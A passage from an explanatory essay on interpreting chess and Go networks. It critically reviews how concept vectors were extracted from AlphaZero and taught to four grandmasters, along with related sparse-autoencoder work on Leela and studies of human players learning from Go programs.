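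Testing many features also lets some pass by chance. If a researcher tested all 16,384 features in one of Lin and colleagues' transcoders at a 5% significance level, about 820 would pass even if none were useful. The best candidates therefore need a second test on new positions.

The choice of game results matters too. In human games, a feature might fire in openings that stronger players prefer, and so predict wins without describing any advantage on the board. Adding the players' ratings to both regressions would help. In self-play, both copies of KataGo could treat a circular group as safe and never attack it, so a feature that marked the group as safe would predict those games well. Tablebase results avoid both problems.

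Even a large and reliable $\gamma$ doesn't show why positions with the feature are better. The feature might fire when a rook is well placed, or when the king is on a square that usually goes with a well-placed rook. The regression shows that the feature carries information missing from the list, but the researcher still has to find out what that information is.

### Answers without concepts

A tablebase gives the correct result for every position it covers, but no explanation. Chess players met this problem decades before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. Michie (1985) describes how two masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played against Ken Thompson's table for queen against rook. They wanted to know the strategy behind its moves, but the only available answer was "It's in the table," because the table contained no goals or themes.

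The AI researchers Danny Kopec and Donald Michie named the problem in the title of a 1983 report, *Mismatch Between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), Michie and Hayes-Michie asked whether some subjects are so complex that no effective human concepts for them exist or could be constructed. They chose chess endgames as test cases to keep the work cheap and easy to control.

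They started with two bishops against a knight, an ending that the endgame expert John Roycroft studied and partly mastered. They then moved to two bishops against a queen, an ending with about 100 million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked each to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments be kept private.

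Three replies out of 13 are weak evidence that an ending lies beyond human concepts, since a grandmaster could have many reasons not to answer. People later learned from Thompson's tables. The grandmaster John Nunn analysed more than twenty of these endings in three books published between 1992 and 1995.

A network feature may be easier to learn from than a table that stores a separate answer for every position. A network has to handle far more positions than it could memorize, so a feature that improves its play across many of them probably reflects something they have in common. People may not be able to grasp this common property, and the most direct way to find out is to try teaching it to them.

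## How were concepts outside the human vocabulary extracted from AlphaZero?

Researchers first measured how much of AlphaZero's activity known chess concepts could account for. In a later study, researchers searched without human labels for directions in the activations that separate the lines of play AlphaZero chooses from the ones it rejects. They then tried to discard the directions that match ideas people already have.

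### Known concepts and unexplained factors

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues started with concepts players already had. They took the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as king safety and mobility, and coded 116 more concepts. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. Many of the probes were accurate, although AlphaZero was never trained on human games. Probes on the raw input or on a network with random weights usually did badly, so training must have made the information easier to read.

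For most concepts, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off or fell, typically after the tenth of 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers were either choosing a move or computing things that weren't on their list of concepts.

A probe can fit a coded concept poorly for an ordinary reason. The probe for Stockfish's total score made a few very large errors. In all 12 extreme cases where its prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead through exchanges, while Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to because Stockfish's search can do so.

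McGrath and colleagues also broke up the activations without using labels. Each layer has 256 numbers for every square, none of them negative. A technique called non-negative matrix factorization approximates these numbers as a sum of a few fixed patterns, or factors:

$$\mathbf{z} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{36} \omega_k\,\mathbf{f}_k, \qquad \omega_k \ge 0$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of 256 numbers for one square, $\mathbf{f}_k$ is a factor, and $\omega_k$ is its strength on that square. Some factors were easy to interpret. One showed where the player's pieces could move diagonally, and another counted the enemy pieces that could move to each square.

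Most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained, but the researchers didn't present them as new chess knowledge. They suggested that 36 might be the wrong number of factors, that the activations for a square might not describe that square, or that some factors might be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers. Unrelated ideas could also easily share a factor, because there were so few factors for 256 numbers.

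### Knowledge that only the machine has

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap: Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero" uses $H$ for human knowledge and $M$ for machine knowledge. The overlap, $M \cap H$, is shared knowledge, and $M - H$ is machine knowledge that humans lack. The paper's example of $M - H$ is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

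Schut and colleagues include in $M - H$ both ideas nobody has named and new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas, such as using a well-known kind of sacrifice in positions where players wouldn't consider it. They exclude strength that comes purely from computing power.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It counts as knowledge if it helps with a task, and as a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. The test of usefulness is whether another player, human or machine, can learn the concept from examples and apply it in new positions.

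The search was for "dynamic" concepts, which explain a plan covering several moves. Most of the rules in earlier sections describe a single board position, so few could express such a concept.

### Finding a concept vector

Schut and colleagues wanted positions that required advanced knowledge, so they compared the final AlphaZero with an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower. (By the usual Elo formula, a player with a 75-point advantage scores about 61% on average.) They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a range of standard openings and kept the 3,974 positions in which the two versions' policies preferred different moves. If the final version is right in such a position, AlphaZero learned the correct move late in training.

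For each position, AlphaZero's tree search produced the line of play it chose and one or more lines it rejected. The lines were 5 or 10 moves long, counting each player's moves separately. A rejected line had to be clearly worse, with a value at least 0.20 lower, noticeably fewer visits from the search, or both. This excluded cases where AlphaZero chose more or less arbitrarily between equal lines.

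The method assumes that AlphaZero prefers the chosen line because it contains more of some concept, such as active pieces. The concept vector should therefore give the chosen line a higher score at every step:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \;\ge\; \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

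Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the concept vector, and $\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t}$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line. $\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t,j}$ is the corresponding list for a rejected line that branches off after $j$ moves. $T$ is the length of the lines, and $\tilde{T}$ is the latest point at which a rejected line can branch off. The product $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}$ is the concept's score in a position. Minimizing $\|\mathbf{v}\|_1$, the total size of the entries in $\mathbf{v}$, sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. If the chosen line avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, the method reverses the inequality.

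A vector of zeros would satisfy this formula as written, so a working version needs an extra condition, such as a minimum margin of 1 between the two scores. This invented example uses that margin and only three activations per position:

| Position | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| After two moves | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

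The best solution is $\mathbf{v} = (0.5, 0, 0)$. With it, the chosen line scores 1.5 and then 2, and the rejected line scores 0.5 and then 1. The second and third activations don't consistently favour the chosen line, so their weights are zero.

Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues mainly searched layer 19, which has 16,384 activations for a whole board. A 10-move line with rejected lines branching off at six points gives at most 60 inequalities. With so many more activations than inequalities, a solution will almost always exist, even if no single concept explains AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates may be known concepts or may apply to only one position. The case for new concepts therefore depends on the filters they applied afterwards.

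### Checks on labelled concepts

Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. They fitted a vector to some of the examples and measured how often its inequalities held on the rest. These are the results for layer 19:

| Type of concept | Inequalities that held on new examples |
|---|---|
| A type of piece is on the board | 99% |
| Terms in Stockfish's evaluation function | 76% |
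| Strategic themes, such as knight outposts and open files | 92% |
| Specific openings | 99% |

A random vector would be right about half the time, so the 76% average is roughly midway between chance and a perfect score. Oddly, the vector for White's king safety in the middlegame scored 100%, while the vector for a version of the same term that blends the middlegame and endgame scored 0%.

The piece test was easy because the positions in each pair differed only by the removal of one type of piece, and AlphaZero's input already includes the location of every piece. The strategic themes are a better test because Schut and colleagues used chosen and rejected lines for both these and the new concepts. But people had already grouped the 100 positions for each theme, and the method has to find new concepts without such a grouping.

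They also tested whether AlphaZero's moves depend on the vectors, by moving the activations towards a theme's vector:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z} + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|\mathbf{z}\|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}\,\mathbf{v}$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the overall size of the change, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it pushes towards $\mathbf{v}$. The change could improve AlphaZero's performance on puzzles about the theme, and the vectors that had done best on new examples helped most.

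The formula also shrinks the original activations. Schut and colleagues got their best results with $\beta = 0.01$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the formula shrinks the activations by 10% and adds a vector only 0.1% as long as the original activations. The advantage of the better vectors suggests that direction matters, but a random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison.

### Teaching a student network

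A prototype of a concept is a position in which the concept's vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line higher than a rejected one at every step. In one example, White's queen and rooks are massed against Black's king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

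Even a meaningless vector would have some prototypes. If each step were an independent coin toss, a random vector would favour the chosen line at all five steps in one position out of 32. A search of 30,000 positions would then yield over 900 prototypes. The real number could be higher because successive positions in a line resemble each other.

The first filter therefore tests whether a concept's prototypes have something in common that another network can learn. AlphaZero is the teacher, and the student is an earlier version of it from the same training run. The student has to know how to play chess but not know the concept, so Schut and colleagues chose the latest version that agreed with AlphaZero's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then trained it to copy AlphaZero's policy on some of the prototypes:

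$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x} \sum_{m} \pi_t(m \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(m \mid x)}{\pi_s(m \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_t(m \mid x)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to move $m$ in position $x$, and $\pi_s(m \mid x)$ is the student's. The loss is zero when the two policies are identical. After training, the researchers counted how often the student's top move matched AlphaZero's on prototypes that weren't used in training.

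Another copy of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also with AlphaZero's policy as the answer. The student trained on the concept's prototypes improved faster on new prototypes than this copy did. For the concepts shown in the paper, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes raised the student to a level that AlphaZero took 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore have been better teaching material in general, as well as examples of a particular idea.

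This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to their choice of student, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a student tried and failed to learn each rejected concept.

The student was sometimes very weak. In the published learning curves, it is a version of AlphaZero from 16,000 training steps. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the version at that stage estimated piece values only crudely and lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000 steps, so a concept that is new to such a student could be familiar to any club player.

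The test also doesn't check whether the concept is correct. If AlphaZero had a blind spot like KataGo's mistake about circular groups, a student could learn it from prototypes as easily as a good idea. Before making puzzles for people, Schut and colleagues did discard positions where AlphaZero's evaluation disagreed with the results of games it played against itself. That would catch some misjudgments, but not ones that both sides share.

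### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter is meant to remove concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games, ran them through AlphaZero's network, and recorded the activations. For each set, they calculated the rank, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. They treat this as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

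| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the network's main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (part that estimates the result) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (part that estimates the result) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (part that chooses moves) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the rank is about 5% higher for AlphaZero's games than for human games, although the input ranks are almost the same. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games, and they searched layers 19 and 23 for new ones.

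To score a particular concept, they found the main directions of variation in each set of activations and tried to rebuild the concept vector from them:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \Big\|\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\,\mathbf{u}^{h}_i\Big\|^2 \;-\; \min_{\boldsymbol{\gamma}} \Big\|\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i\,\mathbf{u}^{a}_i\Big\|^2$$

The directions $\mathbf{u}^{h}_i$ come from human games and $\mathbf{u}^{a}_i$ from AlphaZero's, and $k$ is the number of directions used from each. The weights $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the ones that give the most accurate copy. The first term is the error with human directions and the second is the error with AlphaZero's, so a positive score means that AlphaZero's directions give a more accurate copy.

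Suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and there is one direction from each set. The human direction is (1, 0), so the best copy along it is (0.6, 0), with an error of 0.64. AlphaZero's direction is (0.8, 0.6), which gives an error of about 0.08. The novelty score is the difference, about 0.56.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

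### Does the score measure novelty?

The two sets of games could differ in variety despite their similar input ranks. Suppose the input has two numbers, one for a knight on f3 and one for a castled king. Human games contain positions with only the knight, (1, 0), and positions with only the castled king, (0, 1). AlphaZero's games also contain positions with both, (1, 1). Both sets have an input rank of 2, because (1, 1) is the sum of the other two. If the network has a third number that is 1 only when both are present, its activations have rank 2 for the human games and rank 3 for AlphaZero's. The extra direction comes from a familiar combination that happened to be missing from the human sample.

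Ranks also don't identify which directions are missing from which games. Human games have fewer directions in total but might still have some that AlphaZero's games lack, so the difference of 412 at layer 19 is not a count of new concepts.

Another problem is that the activations for both sets of games came from AlphaZero's network. Because the network learned from positions like those in its own games, its activations may distinguish more finely among those positions than among positions typical of human play. The comparison would miss any distinction that people make but AlphaZero doesn't. Running both sets through a network trained on human moves, such as Maia-2, would help check this. If the human games had the higher rank in that network, the result of the comparison would depend on the network as well as on the games.

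The concept vectors also come from AlphaZero's own games and search lines, which may make them easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's directions whether or not the idea is new. Schut and colleagues could test this by extracting vectors for known concepts, such as knight outposts, from AlphaZero's games in the same way and scoring them. If about 73% of those also passed, the score would not distinguish new ideas from old ones.

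The idea behind a plan can be absent from 17,184 positions and still be part of human understanding. Players know many plans they rarely use, because the plans are risky or opponents prevent them. In one of the study's puzzles, AlphaZero forces an immediate draw. A strong player could easily understand this but would avoid it, since playing on involves no risk and the opponent might make a mistake. A high novelty score could therefore reflect a difference in style or aims rather than knowledge.

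Schut and colleagues recognize that novelty is partly subjective. They note that any complex new concept will probably be related to broad ideas players already know, such as sacrificing material for long-term gains, and that any description of it in words will sound familiar. They argue that a concept can still be new if it applies those ideas to particular arrangements of pieces in a way that players wouldn't.

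Schut and colleagues built a network to see how the new concepts relate to familiar ones, linking two concept vectors wherever one's score helped predict the other's. The network contained 29% of all possible links, so many that it's hard to tell from them what a concept means. One new concept had its strongest links to two familiar ones, space (control of territory on the board) and recapturing pieces.

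### What the study implies for unmatched features

Schut and colleagues make a reasonable case that AlphaZero uses some ideas that strong players don't. Their case is strengthened by the fact that four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying prototype positions. The study makes it more plausible that some unmatched features represent novel concepts. But it used neither a sparse autoencoder nor a list of rules, so it provides no evidence about any particular unmatched feature and can't show what share of them are novel.

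A concept vector might not correspond to a single dictionary feature. The vectors at layer 19 cover the whole board, while the features in Lin and colleagues' Leela transcoders fire on individual squares. A concept could therefore be spread over many features, each of which matches an ordinary rule. The concept-extraction method also misses concepts that a single direction can't capture, and it looks for one concept behind each plan when there may be several.

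A researcher with access to AlphaZero could train a dictionary on layer 19 and look for features that predict the scores of the surviving concept vectors. Outside researchers can't do this because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The prototypes from the human study are public, though, so anyone could run them through Leela and check whether prototypes of the same concept share any features that match no known human concept.

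### Comparing lines of play in Leela

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined the comparison of chosen and rejected lines with a dictionary for Leela. The autoencoder receives the activations from a starting position together with those from a later position, which comes from either the chosen line or a rejected one. Its 2,048 features form two groups. "Common" features are supposed to describe what the two lines share, and "differentiating" features what sets them apart. An extra term in the training loss encourages this division:

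$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{c}^{+}-\mathbf{c}^{-}\|_1 + \|\mathbf{d}^{+}\odot\mathbf{d}^{-}\|_1\Big]$$

The lists $\mathbf{c}^{+}$ and $\mathbf{c}^{-}$ hold the strengths of the common features in the chosen and rejected lines, and $\mathbf{d}^{+}$ and $\mathbf{d}^{-}$ hold those of the differentiating features. The first part of the loss is smallest when each common feature is equally strong in both lines. The second part multiplies $\mathbf{d}^{+}$ and $\mathbf{d}^{-}$ entry by entry, written $\odot$, so a differentiating feature adds to the loss only if it is active in both lines.

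The division was not very successful. Poupart trained a classifier to tell from the features whether a position came from a chosen or a rejected line. Its F1 score was 0.54 with the common features, 0.57 with the differentiating ones and 0.58 with both, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its text says the common features did better.) Some features responded to a single square, such as a1, and others to a single line of play, as if the autoencoder had memorized it.

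Poupart also took the lines from Leela's raw output, without a tree search, so a "chosen" line reflects only the network's initial preference. That preference can be badly wrong, as in Lin and colleagues' checkmate position. A method like Poupart's would treat the pawn capture that Leela preferred there as the better line, and a feature that favoured the capture could be part of the mistake.

Poupart describes the findings as new strategic concepts, but the two features presented in detail, which Poupart selected by hand, seem to track the protection of pieces and threats by rooks. Players know both ideas well. Nobody has scored these features against a list of rules. Doing so would show whether the differentiating features match no rule more often than the common ones do, as one might expect if Leela's plans depend on ideas that people haven't named.

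## What did teaching the concepts to grandmasters show?

Four leading grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its analysis for about an hour. This suggests that people can at least partly learn the extracted concepts. But the study was small and had no control group, so the players may only have got used to AlphaZero's general style.

### The study

Schut and colleagues recruited Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who had all won a world championship of some kind by the time the final paper appeared in 2025. Each player worked at home on puzzles made from concepts that had passed the filters for teachability and novelty. Each puzzle was a prototype position whose solution was the move AlphaZero chose.

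In the first phase, each player spent two hours on four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and a few alternatives. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The puzzles were split at random between the first and third phases. The players never received a name or description for any concept, so they had to work out what the positions had in common.

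Each player had a different set of concepts, 13 in total. Schut and colleagues wanted to try as many as possible because they couldn't tell in advance which ones people could learn.

Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave the wrong reasoning for it. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another, which counted as wrong. The other move may sometimes have been just as good. Schut and colleagues describe one drawn position with many reasonable moves as a poor puzzle. They did not require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly short-term tactics. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero and only indirectly the quality of the chess.

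### The scores

The paper doesn't say which score belongs to which player.

| Player | Correct before studying | Correct after studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | +21 |

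The last row is a calculation from the published results. (The 2025 version prints player 4's second score as 7 of 15, but the published percentages fit 7 of 16.)

If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall gain would run from about 3 to 39 percentage points. So the scores probably rose by more than luck would explain, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Player 1 accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. The other three players together went from 13 of 40 correct to 19 of 40, which could easily be luck.

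Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in that average) of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because an average of 0.85 with this mix of rises, ties and falls requires one of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but much less clearly. In a simpler test that counts only rises and falls, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen by luck about 11% of the time.

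The results for individual concepts are even weaker, because each is based on four puzzles before and four after. Across both phases, 36% of the answers were correct. If every answer had a 36% chance of being correct and nobody learned anything, four or five of the 13 concepts would show an improvement by chance. The results therefore don't show which of the eight concepts the players really learned.

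### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One grandmaster improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one of the first-phase puzzles, this player moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5 (9.Bg5), which tempts Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 and can't move back.

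In one possible continuation, Black castles, which puts the king behind that pawn. White's queen captures a pawn in the centre, and Black moves a knight so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, which players usually value at 9 points, for two pieces worth about 6 points together. White still has the better position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

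Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already know about provoking pawn weaknesses. They suggest that the new part may be the queen sacrifice, because White gets no immediate win from it and continues to develop pieces. But the sacrifice doesn't appear in AlphaZero's main line, where Black exchanges knights first and White ends up slightly better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" and explained, without mentioning the sacrifice, that the pawn on h6 makes one of Black's plans less effective and gives White's pawns something to attack.

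In the third phase, the same player found two of AlphaZero's moves. One forces an enemy rook into a passive position before White plays on the other side of the board. The other improves a bishop while discouraging White from advancing a pawn. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's, while exploiting tactical weaknesses. Many good chess moves would fit this description, and the 2025 paper concedes that it may not be clear what the examples have in common.

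### A concept that one player didn't learn

Another concept involves gaining space and activity instead of winning back lost material. In a first-phase puzzle where White is a pawn behind, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance on the king's side, but missed a quiet queen move that supports the plan.

In a third-phase puzzle, AlphaZero plays 18.a4, advancing a pawn on the other side of the board. Black can then use a rook to keep the extra material, but this leaves the rook badly placed, and White keeps pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position. The grandmaster considered 18.a4 but rejected it because of the rook move.

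Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably didn't learn the concept, and suggest that it may be difficult or need more examples. But the player had found AlphaZero's first move before any teaching and at least considered the correct one afterwards. The player may have had trouble judging whether the extra space was worth the material in that position.

### Comments and links to familiar ideas

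The players were generally complimentary. They described some moves as "something new" or "not natural", and one called a plan a very nice idea that was hard to spot. One player called a slow defensive pawn move "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective". That player had preferred a bishop sacrifice, which leads only to a draw, and called that decision "too emotional".

In Schut and colleagues' network of links, the new concept behind 9.Bg5 is strongly tied to space and recapturing. It tends to occur with an increase in White's space, but is less common when White already has plenty. The researchers suggest that this is because space is easier to gain when a player has little of it, and that the concept is tied to recapturing because the plans often win back material later. The concept that the other player didn't learn is associated with active rooks and a less safe king.

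As a check, the researchers trained student networks on one concept and tested them on others. After adjusting for how easy each concept was to learn, they found that the students did better on concepts linked to the one they had learned than on unlinked ones. So the links probably reflect some shared content. But even when a plan involves space and recapturing, those two ideas may not explain why AlphaZero chose it.

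### What else could explain the improvement?

Random assignment prevents a systematic difference in difficulty between phases, but with so few puzzles, some players could still have had easier ones in the third phase by luck.

A more serious problem is that the players may have learned a general lesson from AlphaZero's solutions. After seeing a dozen of them, a grandmaster might realize that the answer is often a quiet, surprising move and start looking for one. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the improvement, but they argue that top players are less susceptible because they already look for ideas that aren't obvious. That is plausible for chess in general, though the players still had to learn which kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play.

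A control group could study AlphaZero's analysis of random positions and then try the same third-phase puzzles. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with similar controls, comparing useful explanations of forks and pins with placebo explanations and with no explanations. Finding enough grandmasters would be a problem. Suppose that random positions would raise scores to 35% and concept prototypes to 46%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 300 answers in each group, or roughly 26 players solving 12 puzzles each. An easier alternative would be to add puzzles for an untaught concept to each player's third phase. If players improved just as much on those, they would probably have learned something general.

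The student networks did have a control trained on random positions, and they learned faster than the control. This is the best evidence that the prototypes of a concept have something specific in common. But the students were earlier versions of AlphaZero, so they may learn from examples in a way that people can't. Every concept in the grandmaster study had passed this test, but scores did not rise on 5 of the 13.

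A blog post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, questions whether the players lacked the concepts before the teaching. Its author argues that grandmasters often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject it because they miss an important move several steps later. The low initial scores might then reflect AlphaZero's superior calculation. This explanation fits the third-phase comments in which players mentioned the correct move but chose another. It weakens the claim that the concepts were new to the players, but it doesn't explain why scores rose, since an hour of study is unlikely to make a grandmaster much better at calculating.

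To test this, researchers could ask players to list the ideas they see in a position before choosing a move. Schut and colleagues haven't published the players' individual answers, for privacy reasons, so nobody else can check how often the first-phase comments already contained AlphaZero's idea. No replication of the study seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### Learning from engines without extracting concepts

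Go players have learned from AI on a much larger scale, without being taught concepts extracted from a network. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. Move quality changed little for decades, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong Go programs became available.

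The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence of moves not seen in earlier games. Before AlphaGo's victory, these novel moves gave a winning chance about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved.

Memorizing the programs' moves can't fully explain this. Move quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a new position. Players could still have memorized local patterns that recur in new positions, though. And because KataGo rated the moves, players who adopted its mistakes would appear to improve.

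*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), an earlier paper, gives a better idea of what the players learned from. It analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals. Move quality improved only slightly while players could see AlphaGo's games but not its analysis. It improved much more after the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that shows the moves it considered, their winning chances and the likely continuations. Players whose military service kept them from using such programs didn't improve significantly, although they may also have had less time to practise.

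The grandmasters studied much the same kind of material in their second phase. The concept vectors affected only which positions they saw. To show that extracting concepts helps people learn, a study would have to compare how much players learn from those positions and from an equal number chosen another way, such as positions where the player's move and AlphaZero's differ most.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found only a modest and short-lived change in opening moves after superhuman programs appeared. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. In professional games, this dependence began to rise around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and peaked in 2016–2019. Both studies measure style rather than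 quality, so they don't contradict the improvement in moves. They do suggest that AlphaGo sped up some changes that were already happening.

In chess, the evidence for a recent improvement is weaker. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that their quality mostly rose steadily over four decades. Neural-network engines had not yet made a significant difference to the best players. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style, but a new style need not produce better moves. Top chess players had trained with superhuman engines for years before AlphaZero, so they probably had less to learn than Go players did.

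Choosing grandmasters may have made an improvement harder to detect. Choi (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that Go players who were less skilled or younger gained more from AI. Weaker chess players might also improve more on AlphaZero's puzzles, but some of what they learned would already be familiar to grandmasters.

### What if people can't learn a concept?

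People can sometimes learn a machine's strategy just by watching it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people and a puzzle in which the best strategy is to accept early losses for larger gains later. They arranged the participants in 30 chains of five generations, and each new player watched someone from the previous generation. Half the chains began with three machine players alongside the people.

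In the chains without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 chains with machines, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines were gone. About 30% to 50% of the players in each generation of these chains also described it in their own words. The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of learning than the grandmaster study, but the strategy can be stated in one sentence, which may not be true of AlphaZero's concepts.

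Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will spread among people only if they can learn it and see that it works better. AlphaZero's chess concepts may meet neither condition. Many of its lines end with White only slightly better, so players get little sign that the plan was worthwhile. Some plans are safe only for a player who can calculate as deeply as AlphaZero. In one position, a grandmaster said that keeping the queens on the board would be worrying, but AlphaZero had found a tactical defence. An hour of study may also not overcome players' habits, such as getting the king to safety early.

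A failed lesson is therefore weak evidence against a concept. As an invented example, suppose that half of a set of extracted vectors represent real concepts, and that a real concept has a 60% chance of raising a grandmaster's score in a study of this size. By the earlier estimate, a meaningless vector would have about a 36% chance of doing so by luck. If the score doesn't rise, the probability that the concept is real becomes

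$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.64} \approx 0.38$$

This is only slightly below the original 50%. If the score rises, the probability goes up to about 63%, so a single success isn't strong evidence either. More puzzles per concept would make both results more informative, but a failure would still be ambiguous if many real concepts were too hard for people to learn.

A convincing success would show that people can recognize and apply whatever the prototypes share. It wouldn't show that the idea was missing from human chess. It also wouldn't show that the idea is correct, because answers are graded against AlphaZero's own moves. Testing correctness would require an independent engine or a tablebase.

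Teaching people an unmatched feature is most useful for finding out what the feature means. A player who learns to predict when it fires may be able to describe the pattern, and a programmer can then try to code it. A feature that nobody learns to predict could still improve the network's play and help predict exact endgame results. It would then contain useful information about chess that people have not yet managed to learn.

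## Can a new rule be written for an unmatched feature?

Some program can always describe a feature. Chess has a finite number of possible positions, so in principle a programmer could list every one in which the feature fires. A short program could also describe the feature exactly by running the network, applying the dictionary and checking the feature's strength. Neither program would help a chess player. A useful rule has to be fairly short, refer only to the board, and work on positions its author hasn't seen.

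### Degrees of describability

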